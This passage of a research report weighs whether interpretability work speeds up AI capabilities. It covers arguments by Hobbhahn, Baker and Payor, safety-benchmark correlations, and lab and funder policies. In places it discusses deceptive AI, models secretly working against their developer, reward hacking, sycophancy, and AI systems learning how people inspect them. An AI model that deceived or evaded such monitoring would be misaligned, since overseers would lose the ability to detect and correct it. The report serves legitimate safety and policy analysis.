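Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways interpretability could improve capabilities. A project might directly produce a better network, although they knew of no case where making a network more interpretable had made it more capable. The closest example they mention is Anthropic's SoLU, a change to how neurons respond that made them easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance. A finding might give someone else an idea, as induction heads did for the designers of H3. Or a tool might help engineers test changes faster, for example by showing whether fine-tuning has taught a model a particular concept.

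Counting ideas would leave out the help with testing. If interpretability tools made every AI researcher 1% more productive, Tadepalli's model implies about 0.55% more progress from ideas. With *a* at 0.6, that adds 52 × 0.6 × 0.0055, or about 0.17 weeks of progress a year, even if no paper credited an interpretability finding.

Hobbhahn and Chan thought it likely that a tool's potential to improve capabilities is proportional to its usefulness for alignment. If this is exactly right, a tool that is twice as good doubles both *R* and *w*, which doubles the net effect without changing its sign. The small effects seen so far would then be a poor guide to the size of later ones, but their ratio of benefit to harm would still be informative. The proportion would not hold if, as Soares predicts, tools become useful to engineers long before they can catch a deceptive AI. In that case, *w* would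 grow while *R* stayed near zero, and the research would do harm for years before it could do enough good to compensate.

They also expected a few findings to have most of the effect. Their example is a breakthrough on superposition that makes language models far easier to understand but also cuts the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. If better algorithms and more computation together raise effective computing power about 25-fold a year, a tenfold reduction equals about 37 weeks of progress. At 0.02 points of risk a week, that adds about 0.74 points, roughly 120 times the harm in the first example.

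The average of 0.3 weeks could therefore describe a field that usually has no effect on AI progress but makes such a breakthrough once in 120 years. A 1% chance of the breakthrough each year implies an expected acceleration of 0.37 weeks from it alone, before accounting for the possibility that others would find it. Past experience provides little evidence about an event this rare. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that publishing five minor results without causing harm does not show that a major one will be safe. They add that interpretability's modest usefulness for alignment so far likewise does not rule out a large success.

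They thought several other possible harms mattered much less than capability gains. Publishing tests for deception might lead developers to train models against those tests, future AI systems might read about how people inspect them, and exciting discoveries might draw more people into AI, though they thought the excitement might also draw some researchers away from capabilities. Training against the tests looks more worrying now that Goodfire and Alibaba have used interpretability tools in training. It would lower *R* in the formula, and the loss might include benefits that earlier research had secured.

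### Baker's argument about who uses a finding first

In the discussion under *Interpretability externalities case study*, Baker argues against most interpretability research because he thinks capabilities are easier to improve than alignment and have more people working on them. From what he calls an oversimplified model, he concludes that even an advance that would favour alignment if the two fields were equal will mostly benefit capabilities. He expects large capability gains before or alongside the alignment gains.

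A commenter replied that another way to improve capabilities adds little if many already exist. Suppose researchers have ten possible routes to a capability gain, each with a 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is already 99.9%, and an eleventh route adds only 0.05 percentage points. If an alignment problem has one known route with a 10% chance of working, adding a second route with a 50% chance raises the total to 55%. The same finding could then be far more valuable for alignment, even if ten times as many people tried to use it for capabilities. But the commenter also conceded that alignment might be so hard that most mechanistic work doesn't help with it at all, in which case *R* would be zero.

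Christiano gave a different answer when a commenter on his defence of RLHF made a similar point. He argued that if capabilities are easy to improve, safety researchers will accidentally improve them more, but capabilities researchers will improve them more too. Safety researchers' share of the progress, which determines how many weeks they add, therefore doesn't have to change.

Baker's point about order still holds despite both replies, because a safety use counts only if it comes before the danger. If a finding has a 50% chance of being applied to safety in time, it has to reduce risk twice as much when it is applied in time to break even. His argument is therefore strongest for general discoveries that need years of further alignment research, and weakest for a monitor or audit that a company can use immediately.

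### Payor's "slack"

James Payor, a commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, argued that the safety benefit doesn't last. In his terms, interpretability researchers try to create "slack", and capabilities researchers use it up. Once researchers understand a network a little better, someone uses that knowledge to design a better architecture or scale the network up, producing a more complicated network that people understand less. He suggested that the knowledge might concern how training signals pass through a deep network, or how to store its numbers less precisely so that it runs faster, but admitted that these examples weren't great.

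Suppose a finding would lower the risk by 0.05 points if dangerous AI arrived today, but loses half its value each year as developers move to new designs. After three years, it would lower the risk by only about 0.006 points, the break-even figure in the first example. In Payor's account, the acceleration doesn't fade, because later systems build on it.

Developers must train new probes and autoencoders for each new model, which supports him. But they can reuse the methods, and Anthropic has already used natural language autoencoders on several models. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 suggests that better designs can also be easier to understand. Another commenter expected capabilities research to move towards more understandable models for similar reasons. Payor replied that someone who builds an AGI out of understandable parts still doesn't understand the AGI. He asked for evidence that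 research like this was making models more understandable faster than it was making them more capable, and conceded that not much had happened yet in either direction.

### Interactions between findings

Adding up separate contributions assumes that each finding has an effect of its own. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* compares research to a technology tree in a game, where players unlock a technology faster if they have the ones that lead to it. Whether a piece of research does net good then depends on what other research gets done. Suppose neither of two findings speeds up AI alone, but together they bring it forward by two weeks. There is no single correct way to divide the two weeks between them, and a researcher deciding whether to publish one has to guess whether somebody will publish the other.

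The formula also gives every week of acceleration the same *h*. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that some abilities could help safety more than they add to the danger. It proposes measuring and improving how well language models reason about subjects like philosophy, where there is no answer key. A week of progress in such reasoning might lower the risk, while a week of progress in hacking would probably raise it by more than an average week would.

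### The x-risk checklist

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed an x-risk (existential risk) sheet, a questionnaire that researchers fill in about their own papers. Eight of its 15 questions concern the long-term benefit, including whether a method relies on human reliability and whether a company would lose performance by using it. Six concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Researchers have to explain how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, and name a way it could hasten capabilities or catastrophe. They also tick boxes if it advances goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency, if the ability tends to go with general intelligence, or if the safety gain comes from better capabilities. Researchers can note doubts in the last question, and no single answer determines whether the work is worthwhile.

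For example, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) studied how to read and control concepts such as honesty inside a language model. The researchers told the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, recorded its internal activity in both cases, and found the main direction in which the activity differed. They used such directions to detect lying and steer the model, and their methods raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points over a standard way of asking the questions.

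In their x-risk sheet, Zou and colleagues wrote that their work did not broadly improve general capabilities, because it only nudged the behaviour of a fixed model. The harm they named was that people might worry less about deceptive AI, which could encourage companies or countries to race harder. Both answers are reasonable for the experiments in the paper, but answers limited to a paper's own experiments can miss the most important use of its methods. Alibaba and Goodfire have since used models' internal activity to choose training examples or calculate rewards, which changes the model itself.

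The sheet also depends on researchers judging their own work. Hendrycks, who helped design it, also co-wrote *Representation Engineering*. In a sample sheet for another of his papers, on whether AI agents behave morally in text adventure games, the researchers say they changed a popular software library to make GPT-2 generate text faster. They call this a contribution to capabilities research, but they left the box for it empty because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. In effect, they estimated *c* themselves and treated it as zero. That was probably right for a small software change, but the sheet doesn't require numbers, so a reader can't tell whether a gain was an hour or a month.

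### What the "Safetywashing" correlations measure

Ren and colleagues wanted measurements to replace verbal arguments, which they found poor at predicting whether a safety benchmark tracks capabilities. They arranged the scores of *m* models on *b* ordinary benchmarks in a table, *B*, and put every benchmark on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differed most. Each model's capabilities score is its row of the table multiplied by those weights:

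*capabilities score* = *B* × *PC₁*

For chat models, this one score captured 70.8% of the variation across a dozen benchmarks. The researchers then ranked the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. They reversed some safety scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model. A positive correlation in the table therefore means that more capable models did better on safety.

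| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
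| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general capabilities. A company could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, which the researchers call safetywashing. On some other measures, ordinary progress in capabilities makes safety worse, since more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more about weapons.

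Even two measures of the same property can give opposite impressions. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error, because the Brier score includes a term that depends on accuracy. For a model that is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure, that term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For a model that is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one gets a better (lower) Brier score.

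These correlations are mainly relevant to *R*. If a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, research on it may produce only improvements that would have happened anyway, and Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist. But a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is useful, because a test that gave random scores would also have one. The method also can't estimate *w*, because it compares finished models and doesn't examine how anyone discovered the ideas behind them.

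In 2025 some of the same researchers released MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy. It establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Steering methods from representation engineering did improve honesty, which is some evidence that an interpretability method can improve a property that scale doesn't.

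Ren and colleagues left out transparency, the area that includes interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks. Anthropic's hidden-motive test could become one if researchers ran it on many models and found out whether audits get easier or harder as models become more capable. Natural language autoencoders use copies of a model to explain that model. A stronger model might therefore describe its own activity better, but it might also have motives that are harder to describe.

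## How laboratories and funders weigh the risk

No laboratory or funder seems to have published an estimate of how much interpretability research speeds up AI. Some have explained how they decide what to release, and a few have given general reasons for accepting the risk. What they spend money on and what they keep private can be better evidence of what they think, but a company may withhold a finding to protect its lead as well as the public.

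### Anthropic's case-by-case reviews

In a 2023 essay on AI safety, Anthropic explained why it works with the strongest models. It argued that some of the worst dangers may appear only in models close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It didn't want its safety research to hasten dangerous technology, but it also didn't want the most careful researchers to be limited to models far behind the frontier. It said it generally does not publish work aimed at general capabilities, because it doesn't want to speed up progress.

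Interpretability can fall on either side of that rule. Olah, who co-founded Anthropic, said in an online discussion that the company considers no area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and has a formal review for difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to describe in detail what Anthropic considers safe. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders see only the papers Anthropic approved and can't tell whether it has ever held one back.

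Olah also said that Anthropic's views on how hard it will be to make AI safe averaged out to roughly equal weight on every possibility. Interpretability was a high-risk bet aimed at the pessimistic ones, in which simple safety methods appear to work and then fail. It might reveal this problem and provide evidence that would convince the rest of the world. If that evidence led companies to stop for three months, the delay would offset about 40 years of acceleration at the illustrative rate of 0.3 weeks a year.

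Before Anthropic existed, Olah had thought about when interpretability would start to improve capabilities. Researchers learn little more from most experiments than whether the error went up or down, and he thought they could get far more feedback by understanding the resulting model. In the image network InceptionV1, for instance, the neurons that detect curved surfaces in three dimensions all form in one place, which suggests that adding neurons there would make the network better at detecting them. But while his group was working this out, someone else added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

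Olah had also asked machine-learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all wanted it to suggest ways to improve their models. He concluded that once it could, the field would grow much faster and would also start helping capabilities. He expected significant benefits from interpretability before then, and said he would be a bit more cautious if it already seemed to be accelerating capabilities. By that standard, Alibaba's use of feature dictionaries to write training data is a reason for more caution now.

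Amodei argued for putting more effort into interpretability in a 2025 essay, writing that people can steer AI progress but can't stop it. He was willing to bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. If both guesses are right, such AI will arrive years before the tools to diagnose it. That gap is a good reason to speed up interpretability, but it also makes any acceleration of the models more dangerous, and Amodei did not estimate how much interpretability might contribute to that acceleration.

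Anthropic redacted evidence about its research speed from METR's assessment because publication could help other developers move faster, yet it has published the method behind natural language autoencoders in detail. Apparently, Anthropic either considers its interpretability methods much less likely than the redacted evidence to speed up competitors, or thinks their safety value outweighs that risk. The redactions also protect the company commercially, so they don't show how much weight it gives to safety.

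Commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* disagreed about how much Anthropic's commercial interests influence its interpretability team. One guessed that the team was under substantial pressure to produce findings useful for capabilities, mostly because people want to impress their colleagues. Another expected the team to choose its own research, with the company influencing those choices through hiring and culture. A third thought the team would be delighted to understand models better without making them smarter, but that Anthropic also supported the work for its possible competitive value. None of them offered evidence from inside the company.

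### DeepMind's choice of projects

Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gave his personal view of spillover in the same 2023 post. He thought the choice of research mattered more than rules about publishing it. If publishing a result would do harm, he thought the researcher should probably have worked on something else with a clearer benefit for alignment. He wanted the field to reward people for understanding models, and said he would be sad if making models better became the way to gain status.

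He considered "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard because the field needs academics, and many of them are excited about capabilities. Before publishing, he would ask whether a result directly helps capabilities researchers without giving them a better understanding of models. He thought it was too difficult to predict what others might eventually build on a finding, and that trying to do so would paralyse researchers.

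Direct help is hard to distinguish from indirect help. Nanda gave induction heads as an example of a direct effect, but H3's designers still had to invent a new kind of layer to use them. To follow his advice, researchers must also judge a project before they know what they will find, which he admitted can be difficult.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained his DeepMind team's switch to pragmatic interpretability. The team did not list the risk of speeding up capabilities among its criteria for choosing a problem. Starting from a safety problem should rule out some projects that would mainly help capabilities, but a method developed this way can still be useful to people building stronger models.

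DeepMind has also put substantial resources into tools that anyone can use. In 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. Training them took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. DeepMind released a successor for Gemma 3 in December 2025. Earlier that year, the Financial Times had reported that the company was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position. However, DeepMind evidently did not consider these autoencoders too valuable or too dangerous to give away.

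### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

OpenAI does not seem to have published its reasoning about spillover from interpretability, but in 2023 it announced $10 million in grants for work on controlling superhuman AI, including interpretability. Its agreement with Goodfire, which OpenAI announced on November 16, 2026, gives a better idea of how it wants to use such work.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of its arrangement with Goodfire. Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to work at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse models' internals. The researchers will mainly work on monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment. They will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who are supposed to use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work continues.

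The other assessors act more like auditors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and will publish two reports. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within it. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work, but was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability.

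Debugging a training run can help both safety and capabilities, as the work on reward hacking does. In describing Goodfire's role, OpenAI does not say how it would separate the two benefits or whether its capabilities researchers may use the findings.

Outsiders may not find out how OpenAI weighs the risk. In September, Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access". But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessor groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on its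 approved list.

The Information reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times the startup's valuation in February. Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

### How Goodfire presents its work

Anthropic has a financial interest in Goodfire too. Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* lists it among the investors in a 2025 funding round. In the announcement, one of the main investors said Goodfire would help businesses "truly understand, guide, and control their AI systems". Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one part of Goodfire's platform finds flaws in training so that researchers can improve a model's output, and the other monitors models in use.

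Goodfire has described its purpose differently for other readers. In early 2025 it wrote on its website that it wanted to make possible "a safe transition into a post-AGI world", and noted that it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. By May 2026 it described its goal as AI that people can understand, debug and shape "like software", which would appeal to any engineer.

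The earlier page already called for "intentional design", and the company was already looking for business customers, so this doesn't show a safety company turning into a commercial one. Both descriptions fit the same product. When told that a tool finds flaws in training, customers expect a better model, while safety researchers expect one with fewer hidden motives. Safety researchers also have to consider whether training will make the tool unreliable, a problem McGrath discussed openly when he set out Goodfire's plan.

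In the 2023 post on publishing, Casper argued that people who work on risky research should have no stake in the profits from it. He also thought researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish. Goodfire and the leading laboratories can't easily meet the first condition, because their staff usually own shares. A large university grant would avoid that conflict of interest but not give researchers access to the strongest models.

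### Groups that kept their research private

A few smaller organisations have restricted their research because of this risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, announced in 2018 that it would keep most new results private unless it saw a specific reason to release them. It worried about speeding up capabilities, and it wanted its researchers to think without justifying every idea to the public. It was looking for new foundations for AI that would make systems transparent from the start, though interpretability in the usual sense was not its main subject.

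Conjecture, a London startup that did interpretability research at the time, published a policy in 2022 that sorted information into secret, private and public to keep findings that might speed up AGI from spreading. The company later moved to other work, but it doesn't seem to have given the risk of interpretability speeding up capabilities as the main reason. DeepMind and Anthropic scaled back full reverse-engineering of models because other approaches were proving more useful, not because they thought the work was dangerous.

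Private sharing is hard to organise among people at different institutions. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, when asked how it would work, said they mostly meant keeping findings within a single research group, and had no good answer for people working alone. The commenter imagined a forum where researchers choose who can read their work, perhaps with a legal promise not to use it for capabilities, but could not quite picture it succeeding. Another commenter warned that outsiders would assume the worst about a field that stopped sharing its work publicly, and that the lack of a community would put off newcomers.

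Some people who worried about spillover in 2023 now work closely with the companies that could benefit from it. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Bushnaq, who expected the understanding needed for alignment to bring massive capability gains, joined Goodfire in 2025. He had argued for keeping the research confidential, not for abandoning it, so joining doesn't mean he changed his mind. But his move suggests that concern about spillover rarely keeps people from taking interpretability jobs at companies.

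### The survey of acceleration risks

Funders face a similar problem, because one optimistic funder can pay for research that most informed people would rather stop. This is an example of the "unilateralist's curse". When many people can each take an action, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it, even if the others think it is harmful.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to fund better measurements of what language models can do in the real world and research on their likely effects. Ajeya Cotra, who worked there at the time, expected this work to bring superhuman AI sooner, because it might attract investment or help developers test their designs. She thought the benefits would outweigh the harm, partly because companies could agree to take precautions once their models reached a measured level of ability.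 To find out whether others agreed, she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time for years on reducing existential risk from AI.

Cotra's *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023; RFPs are requests for proposals) reports 30 responses. The main question was whether the funding would be positive or negative overall, ignoring what else the money and time could achieve. Eleven people answered "positive", 14 "lean positive", four "no idea" and one "lean negative". Nobody answered "negative". Their first instincts were more divided, with 16 in favour and 11 torn.

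Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, a majority would still have been in favour, by 25 to 18 with 4 others among the 47 people asked. The result depends more on whom Cotra asked. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy researchers and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Seventeen respondents allowed her to name them, including Christiano, Soares, Habryka and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. At least two others worked for Open Philanthropy.

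Cotra did not ask how many weeks the research would speed up AI by, so the answers don't include a figure for calculating the net effect. Habryka leaned positive but said his answer depended on the type of project. He thought fine-tuning experiments costing less than about $1 million were probably good, but that paying $5 million to train leading models on many game environments would be bad. Soares answered "no idea". He feared that the tests would give people a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for responding if they revealed dangerous abilities.

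Neither request was about interpretability, but Habryka, one of the best-known critics of RLHF, brought it up in 2023. He was very uncertain whether "generic interpretability research" was cost-effective or even beneficial overall, and less sure than he was about the research Cotra wanted to fund, but his guess was still yes. At the time, nobody had proposed building interpretability into training on Goodfire's scale.

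### What funders ask of interpretability applicants

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have run a similar survey on interpretability, although it has funded the field for years. Olah wrote the interpretability part of its 2021 request for alignment proposals. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, several of them concerned with models' internals. It does not seem to have asked applicants in either round to estimate how much their work might speed up AI. OpenAI considered paying about 125 times that $40 million for Goodfire, so asking grant applicants for such an estimate would affect only a small part of the money now going into interpretability.

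The US National Science Foundation came closer to asking for differential progress. In 2023 it started a programme on the safety of machine-learning systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. The topics included inspecting and reverse-engineering models to find behaviour that ordinary tests would miss. The programme excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard measures, such as accuracy. This rule is similar to Hendrycks and Mazeika's test and has the same gap, since it would not exclude a study like the one on induction heads.

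Other parts of the US government have wanted explainable AI because it would be used more widely. Darpa, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme on explainable AI in 2017 to develop models that soldiers and analysts could understand and appropriately trust, without losing much accuracy. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for investment in interpretability because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. Safety researchers might count faster military adoption as a harm, but these funders see it as one of the main reasons to pay for the research.
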